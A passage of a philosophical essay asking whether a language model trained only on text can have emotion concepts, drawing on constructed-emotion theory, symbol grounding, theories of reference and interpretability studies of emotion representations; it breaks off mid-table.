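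Some evidence suggests that people's own knowledge of emotions takes this form. In *Are the concepts of emotion special?*, González-Arias and Aracena (2022) asked 86 Chilean students to list the properties of emotions, of other abstract things such as truth, and of concrete things such as trees. Causes and effects appeared almost exclusively in the lists for emotions. The students rated emotions about as abstract as the other abstract concepts, but easier to imagine. Stories and advice columns contain such causes and effects. But the students had to write their answers, which favours knowledge that is easy to put into words over knowledge such as what a tight chest feels like.

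The goals of anger also vary. According to Hoemann and colleagues, people may get angry to overcome an obstacle, protect themselves from a threat, appear powerful, repair a relationship, win a negotiation or understand themselves better. So instances of anger have similar goals only within a given kind of situation, which weakens the claim that function unites the category. It may not weaken the case for text, since a learner then needs examples from many kinds of situation, and text has far more of these than one household does.

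Hoemann and colleagues would still not conclude that text is enough. The goals they have in mind are sometimes physical, such as getting warm, and they hold that emotion concepts always serve to keep the body in balance. The child in their example also has her own bodily sensations each time she hears the word. Barrett (2020), in *Hypotheses about Emotional Development in the Theory of Constructed Emotion*, calls affect a "key ingredient" for developing emotion concepts. She also denies ever claiming that words are necessary or sufficient for learning them. Her point about necessity confirms Birch's reading of her, and her point about sufficiency rules out the idea that words alone are enough. Both points are compatible with the view that relations among words are a partial ingredient.

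### Learning a new emotion word from a description

Suppose a woman of forty-five hears the German word "Torschlusspanik" for the first time. A friend explains that it means "gate-closing panic", the fear that time is running out to do the things one meant to do. She immediately sees that the word applies to her brother's sudden engagement and her own late-night search for degree courses. She learned the concept from one sentence, without needing anyone to point out several examples as they happened.

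She could do this because she already understood "fear" and "running out of time". Psychologists call this conceptual combination, and Barrett cites research on it as proof that a brain can make a concept without having a word for it. Conceptual combination shows that a person can get an emotion concept through verbal description. But on the strict view, and on most two-system theories, the concepts she combined were already based on felt instances.

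A text-trained model can produce the same definition and apply it to the brother. The objection is that the model's definition leads only to more words. The model relates "Torschlusspanik" to "fear", "fear" to "threat" and "alarm", and "threat" to "harm" and "danger", but it never connects any of these words to an episode of fear. A reader can understand a new word from its definition only as far as she understands the words in the definition.

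The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made this objection famous in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. A computer program could manipulate symbols by rule, but any meaning they carried would come from outside observers rather than from the system itself, as *What's on the Inside Counts* puts it. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad discusses symbol grounding with ChatGPT, which correctly explains that a child grounds the word "red" in sensory experience. He concludes that such models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and he suggests that some of their coherence comes from constraints in human language itself. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that modern models face a similar problem, even though they work with vectors rather than the discrete symbols Harnad had in mind.

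In *Could a Language Model Know What a Dog Is?*, Travis illustrates the objection with a dictionary that explains Japanese words in Japanese. An English speaker who has only this dictionary would find it hard to learn what the words mean, but she can hope to link some of the symbols to things she knows. Someone with no first language and no experience to link the symbols to would go from one symbol to the next forever.

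### How small a base would be enough

Not every word needs its own grounding. A reader who understands a fairly small number of words can learn the others from definitions. Let *B* be the words that she already understands, and let *D*(*w*) be the set of words in the definition of *w*. Her vocabulary then grows in steps:

*K*₀ = *B*

*K*ₙ₊₁ = *K*ₙ plus every word *w* for which all of *D*(*w*) is in *K*ₙ

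If *B* contains "sad", "long", "time", "because", "someone", "died" and the small grammatical words, she can add "grieving" at the first step, since it is defined as "sad for a long time because someone has died". At the second step she can add "mourner", defined as "someone grieving". With a well-chosen base, she eventually learns the whole dictionary. But if *B* is empty, she can never add a word, because no definition consists entirely of words she understands.

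Two-system theorists have used the same idea to spread sensory information through a vocabulary. Borghi describes a computer model by Johns and Jones that had perceptual information for only some words and estimated it for others from the words associated with them. Given this information for "lemon" and "orange", it could estimate some for "bergamot". This works only if some words have perceptual information to begin with.

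Borghi thinks her theory avoids Harnad's problem. She holds that words have many uses, and that one of them is pointing to things, including the varied situations "freedom" refers to. This reply works for people, who have been in such situations, but not for a model trained only on text. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* similarly treats language as a second pathway for grounding, but it assumes that the learner also has a conceptual system tied to the senses, which a text-trained model lacks.

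The stepwise rule, however, describes learning from definitions, while a language model learns mainly from use. Even Travis's reader with no first language could notice that the symbols for "dog" and "keeping a pet" often occur together. After enough study she might know a great deal about how the symbols relate. So the regress shows that the model cannot get a connection to feeling from word relations alone, but the model may still have learned those relations, which are the only ingredient it has on the partial view.

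### Where definitions of emotion end

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard have proposed what the base would contain for emotions. They hold that every language has about 65 semantic primes, simple words such as WANT, KNOW, GOOD, BAD and FEEL that no one can define in simpler terms. They explain every other word by paraphrasing it in primes. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) applies their proposal to language models (an explanans is what explains something).

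Its main example is guilt. In primes, guilt is roughly "I did something bad; I feel bad because of this", together with a wish that it had not happened. This improves on explaining guilt as a combination of responsibility and unpleasantness, which the paper criticises because unpleasantness is itself an affective concept and needs explaining as much as guilt does. Definitions in primes end in FEEL and BAD, which the proposal deliberately leaves undefined. A person can connect FEEL BAD with a bad feeling, but a text-trained model has only people's written uses of "feel" and "bad" to go on.

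The paper tested whether four fairly small language models represent the primes internally. It used 11,902 pairs of sentences that were alike except that one expressed the prime. For WANT, one pair was "The nurse wants to play the piano" and "The nurse played the piano". A simple classifier then used the model's internal activity to tell the two apart. In the smallest model, it was right 91 per cent of the time on sentence patterns it had not seen, compared with about 50 per cent in a control task with meaningless labels. Thirty of the 32 primes tested, including FEEL, GOOD and BAD, passed in all four models.

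In another test, adjusting the internal activity linked to a prime changed the smallest model's emotion outputs about three times as much as the best alternative, which used judgements such as pleasantness and responsibility. All four models also treated a paraphrase in primes as interchangeable with the emotion word. But adding up the primes did not reproduce the model's representation of an emotion, probably because the order matters. Feeling bad because one did something bad, for example, is different from doing something bad because one feels bad. The paper also acknowledges that a feature that merely accompanies a prime in language could pass all its tests.

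These results suggest that a model's word network has much of the right structure. For example, guilt in the network depends on having done something bad, as it does for people. But the tests identified FEEL by comparing sentences, so they cannot show that FEEL is connected to any feeling. If Wierzbicka and Goddard are right, the model lacks grounding for only a few words, including FEEL, because guilt, grief and envy do not each need their own. Still, every emotion whose definition contains FEEL depends on that missing grounding.

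### Part of a concept, or evidence about one

Defenders of the partial view can accept all this, because relations among words can be a real ingredient of an emotion concept without being sufficient for one. If the regress leaves the word network with no connection to feeling, that shows only that something is missing. Arbib and Cuccio (2026), in *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, likewise treat the embodiment of language as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. But even if a concept involves the body to some degree, it doesn't follow that a thinker with no body has the concept to some degree.

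The reply also depends on the word network being an ingredient of a concept, when it might only be evidence about one. Patterns in text might show how people with a concept of sadness use it, without being part of any such concept, just as footprints can show how a fox walks without being part of its walking.

Emotion concepts are for grouping episodes and drawing inferences, so something is an ingredient of a thinker's concept of sadness if the thinker uses it to decide what counts as sadness or what follows from it. If it only helps someone else find out how the thinker makes those decisions, it is merely evidence about the concept. For example, a psychologist's notes on a patient's sadness are only evidence about the patient's concept, because the patient doesn't think with them.

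Suppose a man has just sold his late mother's piano. He whistles as the van drives away and says he is glad of the space. His sister suspects he is sad. His face gives no sign of it, and she may not feel sad herself, but she knows that sadness goes with loss and that people may hide it by acting cheerful. She learned at least some of this from what others said and wrote. Without that knowledge she would have missed his sadness, so it is an ingredient of her concept. Someone who loses a great deal of such knowledge may no longer separate sad faces from angry and frightened ones, as happened with the patients with semantic dementia whom Lindquist and Gendron described.

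A week later the sister wakes up feeling slow and heavy. She can't think of anything she has lost, and no one has said anything to her. She recognises the state as sadness because it feels like earlier sadness. If she had relied on the idea that "sadness is about loss", she would have wrongly concluded that she wasn't sad. So remembered feeling is also an ingredient of her concept, and neither ingredient can fully replace the other.

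A text-trained model that reads about the piano can draw the sister's first inference using the same general knowledge about loss. Because the model uses that knowledge, it is an ingredient in the model too, by the test above. A dictionary, by contrast, contains the statement that sadness is a response to loss but doesn't apply it to a man with a van outside his house. Lindquist, who called words the "glue" of emotion concepts, later joined Li and colleagues in an experiment on how far a language model's knowledge of emotion supports such inferences.

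Something can be a part before it is installed. A spare clutch on a garage shelf is a car part because someone made it to a car's design and it would work in a car. A critic may say that the model's knowledge is more like the stored chlorine in the comparison with salt, which is not yet part of anything. But the word network resembles the clutch, because it came from people who had the whole concept and it works when a person with feelings receives it. The friend's one-sentence definition of Torschlusspanik would have been just as useful if a chatbot had written it.

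The comparison cannot settle whether the model groups episodes of sadness or only descriptions of them. The sister's knowledge about loss concerns her brother, whom she has known all her life. If the model's knowledge concerns only how people write about brothers, its network is a complete concept of something else, not a part of our concept of sadness. A defender of the partial view might reply that the model's words refer to sadness because the people who wrote its training text were referring to sadness, but this reply would also support the view that the model can have the whole concept.

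She can also point to the pattern of errors, since a model with part of our concept should handle the piano better than the heavy morning. Xu, Peng and colleagues found roughly this division in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, which compared how people and language models represent about 4,442 words. Models without sensory input resembled people on features that don't involve the senses or movement, but not on features that do. Sadness has features of both kinds, because its heaviness involves the senses or movement and its link with loss does not.

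## The case that a thinker can have an emotion concept without the feeling

On the partial view, someone who has never felt an emotion has a gap in her concept of it. A defender of the possession view disagrees and can point to people who understand an emotion well without having felt it. A divorce mediator, for example, might never have been jealous. Her partners have had close friends and former lovers, and she hasn't minded. But she deals with other people's jealousy every week. She can tell a husband who is jealous of his wife's tennis coach from one who envies the coach's free time, and can usually guess which remark will start a quarrel.

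Whether a thinker who has never felt jealousy can have the concept of it depends on what having a concept requires. A recognition test requires her to be able to identify her own jealousy by how it feels. An inference test requires her to group episodes correctly and draw the right conclusions from them. A public-word test requires only that she use the word "jealousy" as a member of a community that uses it for jealousy, and accept correction from people who know better.

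The mediator passes the inference test and the public-word test. The recognition test is harder to apply to her. If her partner began staying late with a colleague and she felt sick whenever the colleague's name came up, she might realise within the hour that she was jealous. But she would work this out from the circumstances, as she does for her clients, not from how it felt.

A stricter recognition test would require a thinker to have felt jealousy before. Nobody who accepts the theory of constructed emotion can require this, because on that theory a person needs the concept of jealousy to be jealous. If people also needed to have been jealous to have the concept, no one could ever be jealous for the first time. So constructionists need a way for people to acquire the concept before feeling the emotion, such as watching a jealous brother or hearing a parent name a vague bad feeling. The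 strict view allows both ways of acquiring it.

### Words that mean more than the speaker knows

Two arguments from the 1970s support the public-word test, though neither is about emotion. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain why such people can still talk about beeches. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false about beeches, so her word must refer to beeches. It does so partly because of how people have used the word and partly because she relies on experts who can tell the trees apart. Putnam called this reliance the division of linguistic labour.

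In 1979 Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and knows a lot about it. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says it can't have, because arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. It seems natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis, which means he already had the concept. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for pains like the one in his thigh. There his belief could be true, but it would be about a different condition. Nothing inside the man has changed, so the difference must come from the people around him. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Putnam and Burge both conclude that the content of an expression depends partly on a community's practices and on deference to its usage.

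The same argument works for emotion words. Suppose a man says he feels remorse for his grandfather's crimes, and a friend tells him that people feel remorse only for what they have done themselves. He accepts that he had a false belief about remorse and says he supposes he is ashamed of the crimes instead. If his community also used "remorse" for feelings about a family's wrongs, his first statement would have been true, even though he felt exactly the same. He would group the same felt episodes together in both communities but have a different concept in each.

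This is a problem for the strict view, which implies that the same bound instances should make the same concept. A defender could answer that the man has the same concept in both places, and only the people around him use the word differently. Many psychologists use "concept" this way, to mean something inside the individual.

Putnam's argument matters more for the mediator, since the man in the remorse example has had many feelings. But it is less clear whom she should defer to, because nobody has quite the authority over jealousy that a botanist has over whether a tree is an elm. If she defers to people who have been jealous, someone in the community must have had the feeling, though she need not. That would also help the case for a text-trained model, because many of the people who wrote its training text have been jealous.

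The public-word test may be too easy to pass. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one sentence, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about him is wrong. Similarly, a woman who has overheard the word "schadenfreude" once could use it to refer to schadenfreude without being able to identify a case of it. But she has almost none of the knowledge that makes up an emotion concept.

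The public-word test settles what a thinker's word is about, but passing it isn't enough for having the concept. The test still helps defend the possession view against the worry that someone who learned "jealousy" from text has a different concept from everyone else. If she sorts a few episodes oddly but would accept correction, she has made mistakes about jealousy, just as Burge's patient made a mistake about arthritis.

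### What Mary lacks before she sees red

The recognition test has its own famous thought experiment, which the philosopher Frank Jackson proposed in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. Many philosophers who reject that conclusion reply that Mary gains only a new concept of something she already knew about. They call it a phenomenal concept, meaning a concept of an experience that a person gains by having that experience.

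Before she leaves her black-and-white room, Mary can already use the word "red" correctly. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red and what happens in people's brains when they look at one. But she lacks a way of thinking about the experience of seeing red that draws on having had it. She can't picture red, and if someone slipped an unlabelled red card under her door, she couldn't tell its colour just by looking.

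The mediator likewise lacks the phenomenal concept of jealousy. If "the concept of jealousy" just means the phenomenal concept, she doesn't have it and the possession view is false. A defender of the possession view will say that jealous people have the phenomenal concept in addition to the one she shares with them.

Constructionist evidence gives this reply some support. One man's jealousy may be hot and furious and another's cold and sick, but we don't conclude that the two men have different concepts of jealousy. If instances of an emotion vary as much as constructionists say, there may be no single feeling of jealousy that the mediator has missed in the way that Mary has missed the (roughly) single look of red.

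But the mediator has felt fear, humiliation and longing. She could combine them into a fair idea of jealousy, much as the woman who learned "Torschlusspanik" from a friend combined concepts she already had. Mary has also seen black, white and grey, so she knows what seeing is like. A text-trained model has no feelings to combine. The mediator example shows at most that someone can have an emotion concept without having felt that particular emotion. We need a much stranger example to find out whether a thinker could have one without feeling anything.

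### Chalmers's thinker without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that thinking doesn't require ever having been able to sense. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything and cannot form mental images. He counts interoception as a sense, so a pure thinker has never felt a heartbeat. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still be aware that he existed. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

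Chalmers argues that a pure thinker, one that can think but cannot sense, seems conceivable. It might be an AI system that starts by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers two possible reasons, that sensory experience or representation is part of every concept and that bodily processes are part of all thinking. He thinks the evidence about people supports these claims only for some concepts and some thinking. Even if they were true of all human concepts and thinking, he adds, that would not rule out other kinds of thinker.

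Hoemann and Barrett's claim that *all* concepts involve information about the body is close to the strong kind of claim that Chalmers rejects. He describes his case as a brisk overview rather than a decisive argument, and philosophers dispute whether the fact that we can conceive of something is good evidence that it is possible.

Chalmers then imagines a "pure thinker/talker", a pure thinker that can also understand and produce sentences but has no other senses. It receives sentences as digital input, without seeing or hearing them. Chalmers compares what the pure thinker and the pure thinker/talker could think about.

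| Concepts | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| *Two*, *and*, *cause*, *truth*, *I*, *think* | Can have them | Can have them |
| *Barack Obama*, *water* | Can form only a description that happens to fit | Can plausibly have them, through the words |
| *Red*, *loud*, *painful* | In part at best | In part, by deferring to others or knowing how they relate to other things |
| *Walking*, *dancing*, *singing* | Perhaps a theoretical understanding | Not fully |

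Language makes the biggest difference to concepts of particular people and substances. After reading that Obama was president and comes from Hawaii, the thinker/talker can think about him, much as newspaper readers do, because a chain of other speakers connects it to him through his name. If someone tells it "I am conscious", it at least knows that it has received those words. Depending on how people gain knowledge from testimony, it might also know that someone else is conscious. Similarly, it could perhaps learn from a user's message that the user was jealous.

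Chalmers thinks that the thinker/talker could use "red" knowledgeably in conversation, but only with Mary's incomplete understanding. He expects the same of other sensory concepts, so language wouldn't give the thinker/talker full possession of "painful" either. He does not discuss emotion concepts, and "painful" is his nearest example.

He divides the contents of human thought into experiential contents, which come mostly from acquaintance with experience, and structural contents, which come mostly from the role a concept plays in thinking. The concept of jealousy seems to have both. This suggests that a thinker/talker could understand that a jealous person values a relationship and fears losing it to a rival, but could only partly understand that this is painful.

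So Chalmers's argument counts against the strict view but doesn't establish the possession view. On his account, a being with language but no senses would probably have most of the concept of jealousy but only partly grasp one element of it, *painful*. This is roughly the partial view. A defender of the possession view still has to argue that a thinker can fully grasp *jealousy* while only partly grasping *painful*.

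Chalmers's suggestion about Mary might support this case. He thinks that if she were an ideal reasoner with all the physical facts, it isn't clear that leaving the room would let her answer any new questions. She might only answer old ones faster. Similarly, an ideal thinker with complete information about jealousy might sort every described episode as well as a jealous person could. Lacking the feeling would then make no difference to how it grouped the episodes or what it inferred from them.

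However, no real reader has complete information, and the sister who woke up heavy did not work out from facts about herself that she was sad. But a text-trained model never wakes up feeling heavy and only has to interpret other people's reports of the feeling. It lacks an ability that Mary gains when she leaves her room, but it may never have occasion to use that ability.

Chalmers stipulates that a thinker/talker thinks and understands, but he does not claim that language models are pure thinker/talkers. Whether a language model thinks or understands depends on questions he leaves open, such as whether thought requires biology and whether models have communicative intentions. A model's text input also counts as a sense on his broad working definition. He concludes that lacking other senses is no reason by itself to deny that models think.

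### Whether a model can defer

A text-trained model can pass the public-word test only if its words refer to things. Sceptics object that the model receives only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories. The word "Peano" in the training text traces back through many writers to Peano himself, and this history fixes what the word refers to even if the speaker doesn't know it. They conclude that the important question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the word, which they leave open.

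Critics say that the model would also need an intention to defer. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed the idea that names refer through chains of use, held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models cannot have such intentions. When a person says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They say a model has learned only to predict tokens and draws on no beliefs about bats when it produces the same sentence. They think its sentences merely seem meaningful because readers interpret them, as they might interpret an ant's trail that happened to look like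 writing.

Mandelkern and Linzen had already considered a requirement of this sort. They think it can't be very demanding, because young children refer successfully without being able to say anything coherent about reference or communities. It also can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, because Luke's word would then refer to Gödel. The remaining candidate is an implicit intention to follow the community's use, and they do not claim to know whether models have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention of this kind wouldn't settle which "bat" a speaker means. To mean one kind of bat, they argue, she has to say the sentence because of a thought about that kind.

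Some of their evidence is weaker than their main argument. They say a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is relevant, but this is true only of the initial vector, which the model then adjusts to the context. They could still say that a difference between vectors isn't an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English ones but mean something entirely different. A model trained on that community's writing would plausibly end up with the same internal numbers as a model trained on English, and give the same answers. They conclude that models respond to patterns in text and not to meaning.

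Chalmers describes a similar pair of thinkers but draws the opposite conclusion. He uses Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. Two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on each planet, would use "water" to refer to different liquids, because their words have different histories. Both sides can accept that the machines in each pair are identical, so testing the machines can't settle their disagreement over whether a history outside a machine can give its words meaning.

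Mandelkern and Linzen also ask readers to imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and to mention Peano. Most people would probably accept that he refers to Peano. But Izzy has a body, so his heart can pound with fear and his stomach can ache with hunger. He already has these feelings when he learns the word "afraid". His case is therefore better support for the claim that a model can refer to Peano than for the claim that it can refer to fear.

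*The Vector Grounding Problem* gives an account of reference that doesn't rely on intentions. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière, who wrote the paper, explain its two conditions for a language model's internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of human writers. Training must also have selected the state because carrying that information helped the model succeed. They think further training for accurate answers can meet the second condition, because accuracy depends on how the world is. They don't require senses or a body, since connecting a word to a sensory representation only connects one representation to another.

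On this account, whether a model's state is about an emotion depends on what the training rewards. Suppose people rate a chatbot's replies to upset users. If they give higher ratings to replies that fit what the user is going through, training could favour a state that separates grief from anger, and that state could be about grief. If they prefer warm replies whatever the user feels, the resulting state may track only what people like to hear. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's contents might not match human concepts. They also say that having states with content does not entail having a mind or understanding language. So a model could meet their conditions for having a state about grief without having the concept of grief.

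Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that nobody can inspect another person's inner connection between a word and a thing. We judge whether people refer to something by how they use words, draw distinctions and accept corrections. This makes it harder to justify requiring proof of a hidden intention in models when we don't require it in people. But Rhee does not conclude that models refer as humans do. Human reference also draws on memory, the body and affect, and any reference a model has would be derived from human language.

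### How many inferences are enough

The inference test fits Piantadosi and Hill's theory, outlined in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People cannot directly perceive justice, prime numbers or quarks, but they can learn how these concepts relate to others, and text can teach many of these relations.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same pattern of relations can fit quite different things. Under the logical rule for "and", a combined statement is true only when both parts are true. An electrical gate can follow the same pattern, giving an output only when both inputs are on, without expressing any thought. The Twin Earth thought experiment raises a similar problem, because people on its two planets draw the same inferences about "water" but refer to different liquids.

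A defender of the possession view can respond by requiring a thinker to pass both the inference test and the public-word test. The history of the word "jealousy" determines what the word refers to, and good inferences show that the thinker knows something about jealousy. The mediator passes both tests, while Luke and the woman who overheard "schadenfreude" each pass only one.

It is still unclear how many inferences are enough. Someone who has the concept of jealousy should probably know that it often involves a rival. Perhaps she should also know that a toddler can be jealous of a new baby, or a second wife of a dead first one. Adults disagree about such cases, so if every inference matters, hardly any two people share the concept. If only some matter, we need to know which, and a dictionary definition may not settle that, since Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis despite getting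 part of its definition wrong.

We may do better to treat having a concept as a matter of degree. A two-year-old who calls every bad mood "mad" has little of the concept of anger, and the mediator has a great deal of the concept of jealousy, even if nobody can say exactly how much is enough to count as having a concept. The recognition test has no clear threshold either, since one faint pang at a school dance might or might not be enough to pass it. But a single scale assumes that thinkers who get the hard cases right also get the easy ones right. If a model understood the case of the second wife but not that of the toddler, it would be hard to say how much of the concept it had.

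### How far the dispute is about the word "concept"

A text-trained model fails the recognition test, at least if its own internal states don't count as something it could recognise. It passes the inference test if it groups episodes and reasons about them well enough, which researchers can measure. Measuring its performance won't settle whether it passes the public-word test, because that depends on whether the history of its words is enough or it must also intend to defer to other speakers.

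Defenders of the strict view and the possession view could agree about everything the mediator has felt, said and got right, and still disagree about whether she has the concept of jealousy. That suggests part of their dispute is about the word "concept". They could stop using it and say that she has the public knowledge of jealousy but not the felt knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The researchers may likewise have disagreed partly about what "understand" means and partly about what models can do.

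The two sides also disagree about a factual question, whether people need remembered feeling to group episodes of emotion correctly. If they need it for jealousy, the mediator should misjudge some clients in ways that a colleague who had been jealous would not. If she never makes such mistakes, a defender of the strict view can still reserve "concept" for knowledge that includes feeling. On Barrett's theory, such a concept would help explain how people become jealous, but it wouldn't be needed to explain how the mediator recognises jealousy in others.

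## How much of an emotion concept text alone can teach a model

The mediator could draw on other feelings to understand jealousy, so her success with clients can't show what someone could learn from words alone. Everything a text-trained model gets right about jealousy comes from text.

Li, Su and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test of how much of people's knowledge of emotion a model learns from text alone, and whether the model uses it. Their study, *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference*, appeared in the journal *iScience* in 2024. Drawing on constructionism, they predicted that if language helps make up emotion concepts, a learner with only language should still be able to tell emotions apart.

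### Sorting comments by emotion

The researchers used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to fill in words hidden at random in a very large body of text. It is small by current standards, but nobody had trained it further on users' ratings, and the researchers could inspect and alter its internal workings.

The researchers used 58,009 English Reddit comments, which 82 raters had labelled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, the model had to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a comment expressed it. The researchers used an algorithm to tune a prompt for each emotion until the model answered well on labelled examples, and they kept the model's own parameters fixed. Each prompt was a string of artificial tokens that need not make sense to a reader. They then tested the prompts on comments they had held back.

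Accuracy ranged from 68.04 per cent for realization to 96.43 per cent for gratitude. The model did better on emotions that the raters agreed about more. Gratitude may have been easy because grateful people write "thanks", whereas people who have just realized something have no stock phrase. High accuracy on an emotion could therefore mean that the model has learned a good deal about it, or that a few words are enough to identify it.

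### Comparing two maps of emotion

Li and colleagues compared the model's knowledge of the 27 emotions with people's ratings of them on 14 attributes. These were valence, arousal, resemblance to six stereotyped facial expressions (such as a disgusted face), and six appraisals, meaning judgements about what causes the emotion.

They gave the model each tuned prompt without a comment attached and recorded the activity of 36,864 artificial neurons, units inside the model that each take a numerical value. They treated these values as the model's knowledge of the prompt's emotion. They then used representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between items in one system with the distances between the same items in another.

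Suppose a person rates three emotions for valence and arousal on scales from −5 to 5, and a second thinker gives the same valence ratings but reverses the sign of each arousal rating.

| | Valence, both thinkers | Arousal, first thinker | Arousal, second thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −2 | 3 | −3 |
| Fear | −5 | 3 | −3 |
| Sadness | −5 | −1 | 1 |

The distance between two emotions is

*d* = √[(difference in valence)² + (difference in arousal)²]

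For the first thinker, this gives:

- anger to fear: √(3² + 0²) = 3
- fear to sadness: √(0² + 4²) = 4
- anger to sadness: √(3² + 4²) = 5

For the second thinker, fear and sadness are still four points apart in arousal (−3 and 1 instead of 3 and −1), and the other two distances don't change either. Representational similarity analysis therefore gives a perfect match, even though the second thinker represents fear as sluggish and sadness as more agitated.

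Li and colleagues applied the method to one neuron at a time. A neuron most active for agitated emotions could therefore match people's arousal ratings as well as a neuron most active for calm ones. Each of the 14 attributes matched some neurons, and the matching neurons were spread through all the model's layers.

A match of this kind is still evidence that the model separates emotions along some of the same dimensions as people do, if it covers many emotions. Two unrelated maps of three emotions would often agree by luck, because three distances can come in only six orders. But 27 emotions have 351 distances between them, and a close match across all of those is unlikely to happen by chance. The match doesn't show which end of a dimension is which, or whether the points on the map stand for emotions or only for the words people use about them.

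*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if researchers can measure no difference between grounded and ungrounded representations, they have little basis for saying that grounding matters to the question at hand. The upside-down map shows that whether they find a difference depends on what they measure. Measuring distances would miss the reversal, but asking whether frightened people feel agitated or sluggish would expose it. So would the second thinker's inferences, since she would expect a frightened man to doze off. Distances and inferences together fix much more of the content than distances alone. They still leave open the question from the symbol grounding debate, whether the word "agitated" is connected to agitation or only to words like "jittery" and "wide awake".

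### Switching off what the model knows

A model might represent emotions well but never use those representations. To test this, Li and colleagues set the neurons that best matched an attribute to zero while the model was judging comments. Accuracy fell further than when they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The difference was clearest with 4,000 neurons, about 11 per cent of the total.

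Neurons for 12 of the 14 attributes contributed to accuracy in this way. The exceptions were the disgusted face and self-relativity, one of the appraisals. The model's lack of a body doesn't explain these exceptions very well, because neurons for the other five faces did contribute and an appraisal isn't a sensory attribute. A defender of the strict view might still point to the disgusted face, because people learn what disgust looks like by seeing it. That face also helped to explain how 61 participants judged the similarity of the emotions. Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model would need further, experiential information to use these two attributes.

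The zeroing experiment strengthens the partial view against the objection that patterns in text might only be evidence about other people's concepts, as footprints are evidence of a fox. RoBERTa relied on information about valence and appraisals to identify remorse or grief. That information is an ingredient in the model by the same test that made the sister's knowledge about loss an ingredient of her concept.

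### Whether language is sufficient

Li and colleagues conclude that knowledge from language is "sufficient, at least in principle" for telling emotions apart in meaningful contexts. The tuned prompts make this less clear-cut, because the researchers adjusted the prompt for remorse to fit human raters' decisions about which comments expressed it. They froze the model so that this process could not alter what it had learned from text, but the prompt itself could still carry some information about what people count as remorse.

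The same problem affects the comparison of maps, because the researchers measured how the neurons responded to the tuned prompts. If raters gave the labels "anger" and "annoyance" to similar comments, tuning might have made the prompts for those two emotions alike, and some of the resemblance between the model's map and people's could come from the labels. Using prompts written in ordinary words instead of tuned ones would avoid this.

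The task also suits a learner who has only text. People who post comments have already put their feelings into words, and the raters had only those words to go on too. None of the 14 attributes concerned how an emotion feels in the chest or limbs. Li and colleagues say that their results cannot answer whether emotional feelings are rooted in language. The study supports their claim for cases like the sister hearing that her brother has sold the piano, but it didn't test cases like the morning she woke up feeling heavy.

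Later work has extended these experiments to newer models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* studied several families of models that predict the next token. It traced their emotion representations to specific regions, whereas Li and colleagues had found related neurons in every layer. When it altered the models' internal representations of appraisals, their output changed as expected from psychological theory. Sofroniew and colleagues have done similar work on Claude.

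Steering a representation is more informative than zeroing it. If zeroing neurons hurts accuracy, the model relied on something in them, but it might rely equally on a neuron for calm and a neuron for agitation. If turning a representation up makes the model's output more agitated and turning it down makes the output calmer, researchers know which direction corresponds to agitation and that the model doesn't have the two reversed.

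### Ratings of what people feel inside the body

Unlike Li and colleagues, Xu and colleagues included interoception. They took their human data from two sets of word ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for valence, arousal and dominance (how much control a word makes one feel), among other things. For the sensory part of the Lancaster Norms, 2,625 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including interoception, described as "sensations inside your body". For example, "hungry" might score much higher on interoception than "republic".

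Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions that people had received. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. They then compared how well each model agreed with individual people and how well people agreed with each other. The table gives the difference in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). A positive number means that people agreed with each other better than the model agreed with them, and a negative number means the opposite.

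| Model | Images in training | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Interoception |
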